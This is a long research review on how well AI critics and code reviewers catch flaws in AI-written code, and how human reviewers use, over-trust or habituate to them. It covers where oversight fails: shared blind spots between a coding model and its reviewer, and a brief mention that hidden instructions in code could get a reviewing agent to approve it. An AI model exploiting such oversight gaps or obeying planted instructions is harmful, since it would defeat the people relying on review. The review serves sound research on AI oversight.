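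Experienced engineers judged the comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects, but they did not necessarily maintain those projects. The reviewer has access to the whole repository, but Trębacz notes that it lacks information about what the developer intended and often can't reproduce the full environment in which the software runs, so it still relies on guesses.

### What developers' reactions can show

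By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling every internal pull request and more than 100,000 external ones a day. Trębacz and colleagues report that authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote alone, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests.

These figures suggest that developers find many of the comments worth acting on, but acting on a comment does not prove that it was correct. A developer may follow a plausible but false comment, especially if the change takes little effort, and OpenAI's developers often had Codex make the change for them. A developer may also ignore a correct comment because the problem is too small to fix. The figures also leave out every flaw the reviewer missed.

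This last gap makes the comparison between 46% and 53% hard to interpret. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer still works on Codex's code. But the reviewer and the coding agent are the same model. If that model doesn't know that a library function is unsafe, it may use the function when writing and approve it when reviewing, and neither percentage will change. The team acknowledges that it has no clean way to measure this. It also saw fewer merged changes that later needed bug fixes. This is more relevant to quality, though many other things affect how many fixes are needed.

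Other studies count comments that someone has marked as resolved, which is even weaker evidence. Cynthia and colleagues examined roughly 54,700 AI comments in open-source projects and found that developers left about 29% unresolved. The best predictor of resolution was whether the comment included a ready-made code suggestion, and developers were less likely to act on long or complex comments. The resolution rate therefore partly reflects how easy a comment is to apply.

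Alenezi used artificial project histories to test a cruder measure, which counts a problem as resolved once the lines a comment refers to have changed. Of the program versions that still had the problem, the measure wrongly counted 72.9% as resolved. Alenezi built the histories to expose this weakness, so the figure does not estimate how often the measure fails in practice.

*Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024), an early industrial study, shows similar difficulties. It followed three software projects at Beko, a home appliance company, before and after the company introduced a reviewer based on GPT-4. Developers had to label each comment, and they marked 73.8% of 1,408 comments (about 1,040) as resolved. Yet the researchers counted only 88 commits (saved sets of changes) between the bot's comments and the first human ones, and another 69 after that. One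 commit can address several comments, but the researchers also suspect that some developers chose "Resolved" without making the change.

| Project | Average time to close a pull request, before and after | Human comments per pull request, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| E-commerce portal | 2 h 48 min → 4 h 38 min | 0.14 → 0.29 |
| Management platform | 6 h 6 min → 3 h 7 min | 0.37 → 0.08 |
| AI platform | 20 h 22 min → 30 h 51 min | 0.50 → 0.49 |
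| All three | 5 h 52 min → 8 h 20 min | 0.31 → 0.28 |

Developers may have used the extra time to fix real problems. The only project that became faster also had far fewer human comments afterwards, so people there may have reviewed less. The study had no comparison group, and much of its data came from the summer, when many developers were on holiday, so other causes are possible. The model is also long out of date, but the study is still a useful warning that an AI reviewer can get most of its comments marked as resolved without saving any time.

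### How much work a reviewer has to do

Trębacz and colleagues expected reviewing code to take much less computation than writing it, since checking an answer is often easier than producing one. To test this, they collected issues that an earlier reviewer had found in OpenAI's code and that people had confirmed. They then had GPT-5.1-Codex review the same code under different token limits and counted how many of the known issues it found.

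The reviewer found a large share of the severe issues even when it used only a small fraction of the tokens spent on writing the code. A larger budget mostly reduced false alarms and made its confidence more accurate. But the reviewer consistently found fewer of the known issues in Codex's code than in human code, and a tight budget reduced its performance more on Codex's code. This is a concern because models write a growing share of the code that needs review.

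The test counted only issues that people had already confirmed, so it did not measure whether new findings were correct. It may also overstate recall, because an earlier AI reviewer had found every issue on the list. Suppose some code has 100 severe issues and the earlier reviewer found 60 of them. A new reviewer that finds 48 of those 60 scores 80%, but its true recall could be anywhere from 48% to 88%, depending on how many of the other 40 it finds.

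In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) largely avoided this problem by using tests to decide which code was wrong. They took 90 patches (proposed changes) that AI agents had written for Django. All 90 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, but 55 were judged wrong, nearly all because they failed a stricter set of tests. Three of Anthropic's models reviewed each patch at three effort settings. The models could read the repository, run commands and write their own tests, but they could not see the scoring tests or use the internet.

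| Reviewer | Effort | False acceptance | False rejection | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Low | 67% | 6% | $0.044 |
| | Medium | 47% | 6% | $0.095 |
| | High | 45% | 6% | $0.120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 65% | 6% | $0.023 |
| | Medium | 60% | 9% | $0.027 |
| | High | 49% | 9% | $0.047 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Low | 78% | 6% | $0.002 |
| | Medium | 64% | 20% | $0.004 |
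| | High | 51% | 11% | $0.008 |

All three models accepted fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low, although the difference for Sonnet narrowly missed the study's threshold for significance. Opus gained almost nothing beyond medium effort. If one in six incoming patches is wrong, reviewing them with Opus at medium effort raises the share of accepted patches that are correct from 83% to 91%.

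The reviewers probably invented so few problems partly because they could run code. Of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch, 216 included a reproduction, such as an input and the output it gave. Only 27 of the rejections were of correct patches. Of these, 18 described a real defect that the project's official fix also has, and one described a defect that did not occur. Language models did this counting and nobody checked it, but by their count hallucinated bugs were rarely the reason for a rejection, whereas CriticGPT produced many.

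The high rates of false acceptance are harder to interpret because, for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the issue may not have required the behaviour that the stricter tests checked. A reviewer could reasonably have accepted those patches. The requirement was clear for only six patches, and Opus accepted one of them at medium or high effort. Six patches are too few to show that Opus is reliable, and the classification of what each issue required came from a single language model.

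Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 had described the defect that made it wrong. Together with the 146 rejections that named the defect, this means the reviewers identified it in 52% of all reviews of wrong patches, but both identified it and rejected the patch in only 29%. A person who reads the comments could therefore learn of many more defects than someone who sees only whether the patch passed. This failure differs from the one described in earlier sections, where models detected flaws without explaining them.

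Having memorized the official fix did not seem to help Opus reject wrong patches. Given only the text of the issues, Opus could reproduce 67% of the lines in the official fixes that did not appear in that text. At medium effort, it accepted 64% of the wrong patches for issues whose fix it had memorized completely, compared with 27% where it had memorized only part. Shen and colleagues suggest that Opus may compare a patch with the memorized fix instead of checking the patch itself. This explanation is tentative because the issues with fully memorized fixes may also have been harder to review.

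### When a weaker reviewer can check a stronger agent

*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether older or smaller models can review the work of newer coding agents. The six reviewer models ranged from the small Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1. The main test used 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to resolve software issues, of which 101 were defective, most often because something was missing.

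One example in their collection shows why omissions are hard to see. An issue asked whether Django's `isnull` lookups should reject values other than True and False. The agent's patch added a guard that used this condition:

```python
self.rhs not in (True, False)
```

The guard lets the number 1 through because Python treats 1 as equal to True, so `1 in (True, False)` is true. The condition looks right, and the agent added a test, but a reviewer who thinks of trying 1 can confirm the fault in seconds.

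Llama-3.1-8B accepted all nine patches with omissions in a small development set when it was given only the diffs. Guo and colleagues then gave the reviewer models organized notes listing the requirements and what might be missing, without checking whether the notes were true. With these notes, GPT-4.1 rejected 69% of the defective attempts and 62% of the sound ones in a held-out set of 122, so its objections were hardly informative.

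Giving the models the official test results made a large difference. GPT-4.1 then judged all 122 attempts correctly, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 98% of the defective ones and none of the sound ones. But the same tests had determined which attempts counted as sound, so this mainly shows that a weak model can usually understand a decisive result. Qwen-2.5-72B, however, still rejected 47% of the sound attempts.

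Outside an experiment, a reviewer does not have the official tests, so Guo and colleagues built a system that looked for errors introduced by the patch and then had a model write a new test. They kept a test only if it failed on the original code, because a test that already passed could not show whether the patch had fixed anything. Llama-3.1-8B judged the cases that these checks left undecided. The full system rejected 76% of the defective attempts and 66% of the sound ones.

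The generated tests did little to separate sound patches from defective ones. Patches that passed one were sound 30% of the time, compared with 26% for all attempts, and patches that failed one were defective 82% of the time, compared with 74% for all attempts. The automatic checks settled only 36 of 121 cases, and Llama-3.1-8B caused 19 of the 21 false rejections. Running code evidently helps a reviewer only if the reviewer chooses a test that checks the right thing. The Claude models that Shen and colleagues tested rejected far fewer sound patches, but those models were much stronger and could investigate freely.

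### Unclear requirements and scientific work

In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra review short Python functions without running them. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written the functions, and all of them passed the tests it could see, but 110 failed hidden tests. One reading flagged 10.7% of the defective functions. Eight independent readings together flagged 30.0%, but they also flagged 16.0% of a sample of 150 correct functions.

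An instruction to look for what the visible tests did not cover raised recall by 30.9 percentage points, but also raised the rate of false flags by 20.7 points. A recall figure therefore means little without the accompanying instructions and false-flag rate.

The task description was often unclear as well. The first three families of models that Dong tried missed 57 defective functions on every reading. Two models later examined these functions and agreed that, in 44 cases, the description did not make clear what the hidden tests required. Shen and colleagues found much the same with Django. Some apparent misses are disagreements about what the program was supposed to do, which a critic can't settle by reading more carefully, though the person who asked for the program might be able to.

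Unclear task descriptions also caused false flags in scientific code. Dong used SciCode, a benchmark that divides research problems into steps and tests each step separately. When the reviewer saw a description of the whole problem, it flagged 87.7% of the defective programs and 68.7% of the correct ones. Some of the defects it reported were that a single step did not solve the whole problem. When Dong rewrote the description to focus on the step, the reviewer flagged 72.8% of the same defective programs and 36.0% of the same correct ones.

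Dong also tested the reviewer on scientific results and data, where ordinary software did some of the checking better. A program that compared each reported number with its source flagged all 49 reports in which the numbers disagreed, but none of the 25 in which a wrong number had been copied consistently into every file. The AI reviewer flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one case, it calculated 1 where the report gave 1,000.

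Dong put faults into 140 small tables of data. A checking program based on the documentation flagged 92 of them, the AI reviewer flagged 65, and together they flagged 112. The reviewer detected a mix-up of units because a group of atoms whose radii differed by 135 picometres could not have an average radius of 1.6. But it missed every table with duplicated rows, which a simple program can find. It seems sensible to use a program for the faults it can check and the AI reviewer for the rest.

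The reviewer also flagged 12 of 74 reports that were supposed to be sound. Dong read these complaints and found that eight described real mistakes in how the reports had been put together.

### What human reviewers catch that models miss

Human reviewers raise some concerns that no test could settle. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied them in instruction files, which tell AI coding agents how to behave in a particular repository. These files contain ordinary prose, so the results may not apply to code. The researchers collected 1,912 concerns that people had raised about changes to such files and that other people had then checked. They gave three AI reviewers the full repository as it was at the time and counted how many of the human concerns each one raised:

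| Reviewer | Model | Human concerns raised |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-v4-pro | 3.9% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 1.3% |

All three together raised only 6.9%. People often pointed out that something was missing, or asked whether a rule should exist. In one case, a person noticed that a file referred to a folder that did not exist, while OpenCode praised the file for describing the folders correctly. About a third of Codex's reviews were very short and did not engage with the instructions, which explains part of its result.

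The comparison measures only how many of the human reviewers' concerns the AI reviewers also raised. It doesn't count valid concerns that the AI reviewers raised and people had missed, and it doesn't show how many of the same concerns a second human reviewer would have raised. Yang and colleagues also point to much better results on ordinary code. In one benchmark based on human code reviews, individual AI tools reached 20% to 32%, and four tools together reached 41.5%.

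## What reviewers do with a critique they are given

A reviewer can improve a critique by rejecting false comments, adding flaws that the critic missed, and deciding which flaws matter most. In CriticGPT's critique of the "/safedir" function, for example, a reviewer could delete the complaint about opening files only for reading, add that the recommended function would not stop symlinks, and put the insecure path check at the top.

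Rejecting a comment takes much less searching than adding a flaw the critic missed, and ranking the flaws takes some knowledge of what the answer is for. If reviewers mostly just reject comments, a reviewer and critic together will find little that the critic did not find alone.

### Contractors working from a pre-filled form

McAleese and colleagues gave contractors a review form that already contained CriticGPT's critique. The contractors could keep, edit or delete each comment and add their own. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often edited comments or added new ones.

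With CriticGPT's help, contractors wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than they did alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. The assisted critiques contained fewer hallucinated bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, though more than those of unassisted contractors. The contractors therefore contributed mainly by removing some of CriticGPT's false or trivial criticisms.

The filtering still helped, because the teams balanced catching more problems against inventing false ones better than the critic alone did at any setting.

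On detected bugs, raters preferred the critique from a contractor working with CriticGPT to an unassisted contractor's in 60.4% of comparisons, about the same as the 62.8% for CriticGPT alone. The margins of error overlap, so this doesn't show that the contractors made the critiques worse. But removing false claims did not make the critiques more popular, which is a little surprising. One possible reason is that training had already fitted CriticGPT's critiques to these contractors' preferences.

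The form may have encouraged people to filter comments, since keeping one took no effort. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because labelers in the 2022 experiment also wrote fewer critiques of their own, even though they had to click on a critique to adopt it.

McAleese and colleagues also used a critic to recheck answers, mostly not code, in ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time.

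The comparison makes the critic look better than it is, because the critic had selected the answers it objected to, and these were probably worse than average. Some contractors may also have accepted a false complaint. But in the other 76% of cases they did not agree that there was a serious problem, so they were not approving everything the critic wrote.

### An experiment with 29 developers

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran a more detailed experiment with 28 current professional developers and one former one, who had an average of 11 years' programming experience. The developers reviewed Java and Python programs of 75 to 528 lines, such as a maze generator and a to-do list. The researchers had injected 48 issues into the 12 programs. Most made the code harder to maintain, for example by duplicating code, and the rest were functional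 errors.

The developers wrote 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. In the first, they had no help. In the second, they started from a review by GPT-4, which they could edit freely. In the third, they started from a review that identified every injected issue. The researchers had written this review themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but they told the developers it was generated automatically. This imitated a much better critic than any available at the time.

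| Result | No help | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported per review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Injected issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| Distinct lines commented on, all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes per review (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant, and neither kind of help appeared to save time. Developers who start from a review have to read each comment, understand it and check it against the code.

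Tufano and colleagues report that developers kept, on average, 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised. The supplied reviews averaged 8.8 issues, of which developers kept 7.1, or 81%, so the 89% is presumably an average of each review's percentage. Developers added about 4.7 issues per review themselves, compared with the 7.7 they found without help.

The extra issues were mostly minor. Two other developers rated severity from 1 to 3, and their average ratings were 2.2 for the injected issues, 1.8 for the further issues that unassisted developers found, and 1.6 for GPT-4's further issues. The two raters agreed only modestly, so the difference between 1.8 and 1.6 may not mean much. GPT-4 commented that one method's logic was sound but might benefit from explanatory comments. It missed that the number converter used base 8 for hexadecimal numbers, so 255 would come out as 377 instead of FF. The developers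 mostly kept the comments they were given, though they could have deleted the minor ones and concentrated on serious faults.

### Whether the developers were anchored

Tufano and colleagues think the supplied review drew developers' attention to the places it mentioned and away from the rest of the program. This would be a case of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first information one sees. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the injected issues on average, and the developers added hardly any others.

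Assisted reviewers covered about as many lines as unassisted ones, but they tended to choose the same lines as each other. For the Java number converter, three unassisted developers reported eight issues in places that only one of them had commented on, while three developers with GPT-4's review reported only three such issues.

Some of this overlap is automatic, because everyone who reviewed the same program with GPT-4's help started from the same comments and kept most of them. The 50% result doesn't prove anchoring either. If GPT-4 found only issues that developers would have found anyway, the developers would have ended up at 50% even if they had searched as carefully as they do without help. The drop from 7.7 to about 4.7 issues of their own doesn't prove anchoring for the same reason, since some of GPT-4's comments may have replaced ones they would have written.

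The experiment was also small. In the statistical model, the estimated effect of GPT-4's review on the odds of finding an injected issue was almost zero, but the margin of error runs from roughly halving the odds to doubling them. If half of unassisted developers find an issue, the share who find it with GPT-4's review could be anywhere from about 33% to 67%. I think anchoring is a plausible explanation, but the experiment does not establish it.

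The complete review contained no false comments, so it can't show how well developers filter them out. To measure that, researchers would have to plant false comments as well as real flaws.

### Why the contractors gained and the developers did not

The same behaviour could explain why the two 2024 experiments seem to disagree. If people keep most of a critic's real findings and add few serious ones, a person working with the critic will be about as thorough as the critic alone. CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than contractors did, so contractors gained by keeping its comments. GPT-4's reviews contained slightly fewer of the injected issues than developers found alone, so keeping them brought no gain. Developers given the complete review found nearly all the issues because the review already listed them.

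Other differences between the studies could also have contributed. CriticGPT was trained specifically to find bugs, whereas Tufano and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a detailed code review. The contractors reviewed short answers, while the developers reviewed whole programs with up to seven injected issues. The contractors also rated how comprehensive a critique was, while Tufano and colleagues counted particular issues.

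GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, so developers with a current critic would probably find more problems than they did in 2024. That would not necessarily mean the developers themselves contributed more.

### Reading the critique after one's own review

Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers inspect the code themselves first and use the automatic review as a further check. Suppose a reviewer finds 50% of the issues alone and the critic finds 42%. If the two find issues independently of each other, together they find

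$$1 - (1-0.50)(1-0.42) = 71\%$$

If the critic finds only issues the reviewer has already found, the total stays at 50%. The real figure would probably lie in between, because some issues are easy for both. The reviewer saves no time, since they have to do a full review and then check the critic's comments.

Tufano and colleagues did not test this order, and no published experiment appears to have tested it in code review. The best evidence comes from other kinds of decisions. *Human-AI Complementarity* cites earlier research in which people relied less on bad AI advice when they had to make an initial decision before seeing it.

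Seeing comments early can also help. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which 85 participants reviewed code with or without existing comments. The comments helped reviewers find certain types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. A reviewer who reads the critique after doing their own review could still get this benefit if they are willing to look at the code again.

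Hiding AI output until a reviewer asks for it seems to change how they work. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial of a tool that wrote patches in response to reviewers' comments. Reviews took 5.5% longer when reviewers could see the patches, apparently because they felt responsible for checking them. In a second trial, the tool collapsed the patches for reviewers, who could still open them, and the extra time disappeared. A critique could also be collapsed, although some reviewers would no doubt open it first.

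Another option is to show the critique to the author, who can fix the problems before a colleague reads the code. The colleague then has no list of comments to follow, but may assume that the critic has already found everything important. Trębacz and colleagues had begun to see this at OpenAI by late 2025, when some developers took a good AI review as a sign that code was safe to deploy. The team did not think it was a major problem yet, judging by how often issues still got through.

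### Evidence or a verdict

Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* compared ways of showing people an AI's findings. Crowd workers judged whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate, after an AI assistant had searched the web, selected quotations and reached its own verdict. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. It was right about only 60.5% of them, so people had good reason not to follow it blindly.

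Separate groups of workers saw different parts of the assistant's output. Showing only its search results and selected quotations worked best. When the assistant's verdict was right, this raised workers' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the quotations may be useful even when the assistant has drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

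People who saw the evidence, the reasoning and the verdict did even better when the assistant was right, reaching 86% accuracy. But they did significantly worse than unassisted people when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Seeing only the verdict did not clearly mislead people.

A critique usually consists of a verdict and an argument for it, so the harm done by a wrong verdict with reasons attached is a concern for critique models. In code review, the closest equivalent to a quotation is an input that makes the program fail. An evaluator can run the hexadecimal conversion on 255 and see 377 instead of FF, whether or not they trust the critic's explanation. Many flaws, such as poor structure, can't be demonstrated as simply.

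Evidence may not always be better than a verdict, though. The comparison covered only sentences the assistant was unsure about. The assistant was right on 87.7% of the full set of 1,918 sentences, so following its verdict would have done less harm there.

The benefit of evidence also disappeared as the workers gained experience. In a later round, unassisted workers were right about 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and the fullest display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, made people less accurate. A company that tested its critic on new raters could therefore choose a display that makes the same raters less accurate a few months later.

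### How developers oversee AI-written code

Field studies show how much checking developers are willing to do when they have to oversee AI every day. Most of these studies concern AI-written code in general, whether or not a critic has commented on it.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents on GitHub. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours in the first half of a person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

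Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is habituation, in which reviewers examine code less carefully after many good experiences. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept commenting as much. I don't find this convincing, because better code gives a careful reviewer less to comment on. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality and that the agents may have improved. Planting similar bugs in early and late pull requests would be a better test.

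In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) reported a seemingly opposite trend. Over half of the agent-written pull requests merged in mid-2025 had received no human review, but by early 2026 this had fallen to about 14%, much the same as for human-written ones. Both trends could be real, since people may review more of the agents' changes while examining each one less closely.

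The results also depend on who counts as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues found that the developer who had started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests. The comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) reports that AI agents did much of the reviewing of AI-written pull requests, and that people often gave the agents instructions instead of evaluating the code separately. A count of human comments can therefore overstate how much independent checking there was.

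Interviews give a better idea of what reviewers look at. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, spoke to 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft. Some read every line, especially in large existing systems. But many judged the agent's plan instead of its code, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's summary for anything odd.

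Several developers also trusted the agent more when they knew less. One had released a feature written in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Another gave two agents the same task and felt more confident when the agents agreed. Agreement helps only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

The interviews took place in mid-2025 and the sample is small, so we can't tell from them how common these habits are. But they suggest a difficulty for critics, because a developer who doesn't know Go has the most to gain from a comment about Go and is also the least able to tell whether it is true.

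### Whether human review still adds anything

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that companies should stop requiring people to review routine code changes. According to Monperrus, AI agents can already find defects, enforce style and explain changes to colleagues at least as well as human reviewers, and at lower cost. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on reviews, and a change can wait more than a day for one. As agents find more of the defects, fewer remain for people to catch, but a human review costs as much as before.

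Monperrus is especially critical of having agents write the code and people approve it. Agents produce plausible code faster than people can examine it, so reviewers either delay the work or approve changes without real scrutiny. The company then appears to have a check but gets little protection from it. Monperrus would have a separate agent review each change and call on a person only if that agent is uncertain or the change is risky.

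The habits that Dhanorkar and colleagues found support part of this argument. If a reviewer only looks at the test results, a machine can do that job for less money. But a person who reviews badly under pressure might still be useful if given more time or a better selection of changes to review.

The claim that agents can replace human reviewers has weaker support. Monperrus presents no new experiment and relies partly on studies of older models. In the more recent test on Django patches, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 45% of the wrong patches at high effort, though the requirements were often unclear. Monperrus would keep human review for changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. If unclear requirements are as common elsewhere as in that test, this exception could cover a lot of ordinary work.

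Monperrus suggests catching more mistakes by having several agents review each change and requiring all of them to approve it. If three reviewers each accept 45% of wrong patches and their mistakes are independent, all three accept about 9%. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 45%.

In Dong's test, the mistakes overlapped a good deal. Eight readings together flagged 30% of the defective functions, but would have flagged about 60% if their mistakes had been independent. All eight came from one model, and different models' mistakes might overlap less. Requiring unanimous approval also blocks more good code. If three reviewers each independently reject 6% of sound patches, together they block 17%.

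Monperrus acknowledges that outsiders could hide instructions in their code that get a reviewing agent to approve it, and that nobody has a complete defence against this. The same instructions would not work on a person. Monperrus also accepts that reviewing and coding agents from the same model family may share blind spots, and proposes specialised models for security reviews.

Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to Monperrus, but other research is relevant to the dispute. One common argument for human review is that someone must be accountable for the code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that most initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones, and that reviewers wanted credible validation and a clearly responsible person. Monperrus would still have a person decide where the law requires a named person, but thinks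 wider ethical questions belong in planning and in monitoring after release.

A human approval may offer less accountability than it seems to. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compares the documentation of four coding agents with their contractual terms of use. The terms make users responsible for checking the output, but an approval records only that someone with authority clicked a button, not what they understood. One company, Cursor, documents a product that can approve changes itself, while its terms leave the user responsible for evaluating them. So accountability is a reason to decide who is answerable for a change, but it doesn't show that a person's review will find anything.

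Older research gives some support to both sides. Farrag and Saber cite a study at Microsoft in which only 14% of review comments concerned defects, and Monperrus uses the same study to argue that human review was never very good at finding bugs. But Farrag and Saber also cite research on three large software projects in which parts of the code with little review participation had more defects after release. Other differences between components might explain some of this, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that human review contributes nothing.

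People also learn from reviewing. Agarwal and colleagues analysed 3,100 blog posts and online discussions by practitioners, many of whom worried that shallow or automated review would leave teams with code that nobody understands. Developers who no longer read code carefully might become worse at reviewing the difficult changes that still reach them. These are practitioners' opinions rather than measured effects. Monperrus acknowledges some of the risk and suggests pair programming and mentoring to compensate.

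Some companies are trying something between full human review and none. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes a system that selects eligible changes for their own author to review with AI assistance. The rollout was not a randomised experiment, so it can't show whether people reviewing their own changes this way miss more than a colleague would.

Google DeepMind's fact-checking study tested something close to what Monperrus proposes. The AI's verdict was kept when its confidence was high, and people judged only the 280 uncertain sentences, about 15% of the total. Although people were less accurate than the AI overall, a majority vote among several of them on these sentences raised accuracy across the full set from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when they could also see the AI's evidence.

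This worked because the AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to when it was wrong. For code, the arrangement would fail on changes where the reviewing agent is confident but wrong, since no person would look at them. A company could estimate how often that happens by having people carefully review a random sample of the changes its agents approved.

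## Finding flaws and reaching the right verdict

After reading a critique, an evaluator still has to decide whether to accept the answer. A critique gives only reasons to reject it, so people who work with a critic may reject more sound answers as well as more flawed ones.

Suppose 20 out of 100 answers are flawed. One person judges all of them without help, and another has a critic:

| | Unassisted | Assisted |
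|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers rejected (out of 20) | 10 | 16 |
| Sound answers rejected (out of 80) | 4 | 16 |
| Correct verdicts (out of 100) | 86 | 80 |
| False acceptance | 50% | 20% |
| False rejection | 5% | 20% |

The assisted person catches 60% more of the flawed answers but also rejects 12 more sound ones, so they reach six fewer correct verdicts. Researchers who counted only the flaws found would conclude that the assistance had helped.

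The critic might still be useful. If accepting a flawed answer does $k$ times as much harm as rejecting a sound one, the total harm is $10k + 4$ without the critic and $4k + 16$ with it, so the critic is worth having when $k$ is above 2. The share of flawed answers also matters. If half of the answers were flawed and the error rates stayed the same, the person would be right about 72.5% of the time without the critic and 80% with it. If a third were flawed, accuracy would be the same with or without the critic.

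When verdicts are used to train another model, their usefulness depends on the gap between the approval rates for sound and flawed answers, as with the over-sensitive checker. The critic widens that gap from 45 percentage points (95% for sound answers against 50% for flawed ones) to 60 (80% against 20%). If the false rejections are fairly random, the assisted verdicts would therefore favour sound answers more strongly, even though fewer of the verdicts are correct.

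### True comments and wrong verdicts

A comment can be true and still leave open whether the answer is good enough. One sample from the 2022 study had a question about Noël Oakeshott's family. The model's summary named her parents and her husband and mentioned four children. The critic commented that the answer should give the children's names, with a helpfulness score of 0.94. A labeler agreed that this was helpful, but an evaluator who also agreed could still reasonably approve the summary.

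A labeler can also find a flaw and still reach the wrong verdict. In another text, soldiers take away the father of a girl called Yafa, and the misleading summary changed the father to her mother. The assisted labeler adopted a critique of this error, marked it as critical, and then rated the summary 7 out of 7, the score for a perfect answer. The unassisted labeler found the same error and gave the summary a 5. The 7 may have been a slip, but it shows that a count of flaws found can include cases with a wrong verdict.

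Saunders and colleagues also tried turning critiques into verdicts without a person's help. Their model had to tell an honest summary from a deliberately misleading one. It could use its flaw score, or write several critiques of each summary and treat a critique with a high helpfulness score as a sign of a bad summary. The second method improved with more critiques but never matched the flaw score. One explanation they offer is that the helpfulness score may favour nitpicks over severe flaws. A score for severity might have worked better.

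### Two trials that measured verdicts

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues first had labelers compare summaries with the help of critiques, and checked each choice against the combined judgment of five unassisted people. Critiques made the comparisons faster. Critiques written by people also made them significantly more accurate, but the gains from model-written critiques were small and within the noise. The comparisons needed much more labeling to show an effect, so the team dropped them and asked labelers to list flaws instead. The study's well-known result, that labelers found about 50% more critiques with assistance, therefore comes from a task the team chose partly because it expected an effect to be easier to measure there.

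The gain from human critiques shows that a good critique can improve a verdict. The model's critiques may not have been good enough to do so, which fits the labelers' lower opinion of them. The standard of comparison was also imperfect, because if all five unassisted people missed a flaw that a critique revealed, the assisted labeler's better choice would have counted as a mistake.

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues used a firmer standard, which was whether a program passed its tests. They had a model attempt hard, competition-style programming problems repeatedly until they had one program that passed and one that failed for each problem. Contractors saw both programs, with a critique of each, and had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed. They could not run any code. Their accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, which left plenty of room for critiques to help, but the critiques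 made no significant difference.

The team suspects that the critic was outmatched, because producing pairs that people found hard to tell apart took a great many attempts, while the critic wrote only one critique of each program and could not spot the bugs that remained. The critic was also an early one, about the size of GPT-4, and lacked the search that later made CriticGPT's critiques more comprehensive. The team did not study how more computing power would have affected it. Contractors were not allowed to run code, which probably made things worse because they had to work through any suspicious input by hand.

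The trial found a small improvement, which may have been real. Suppose contractors pick the right program 60% of the time unaided, and the critic identifies the real bug in one of every 20 failing programs. If identifying the bug always leads contractors to the right program, and the other critiques neither help nor hurt, accuracy rises only to 62%. An experiment would need more than 9,000 judgments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

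The same project found that critics catch many more inserted bugs than contractors do, but don't noticeably help contractors choose between two programs. The bugs were of different kinds, which may explain much of the contrast. A contractor who inserts a bug changes a program that mostly works, whereas a model that fails a hard problem may have chosen the wrong method altogether. The measures also differ, because a critique that lists the real bug among many false ones counts as a catch but may not help someone choose, especially if the critique of the sound program reports equally serious problems.

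### A second look at "flawless" answers

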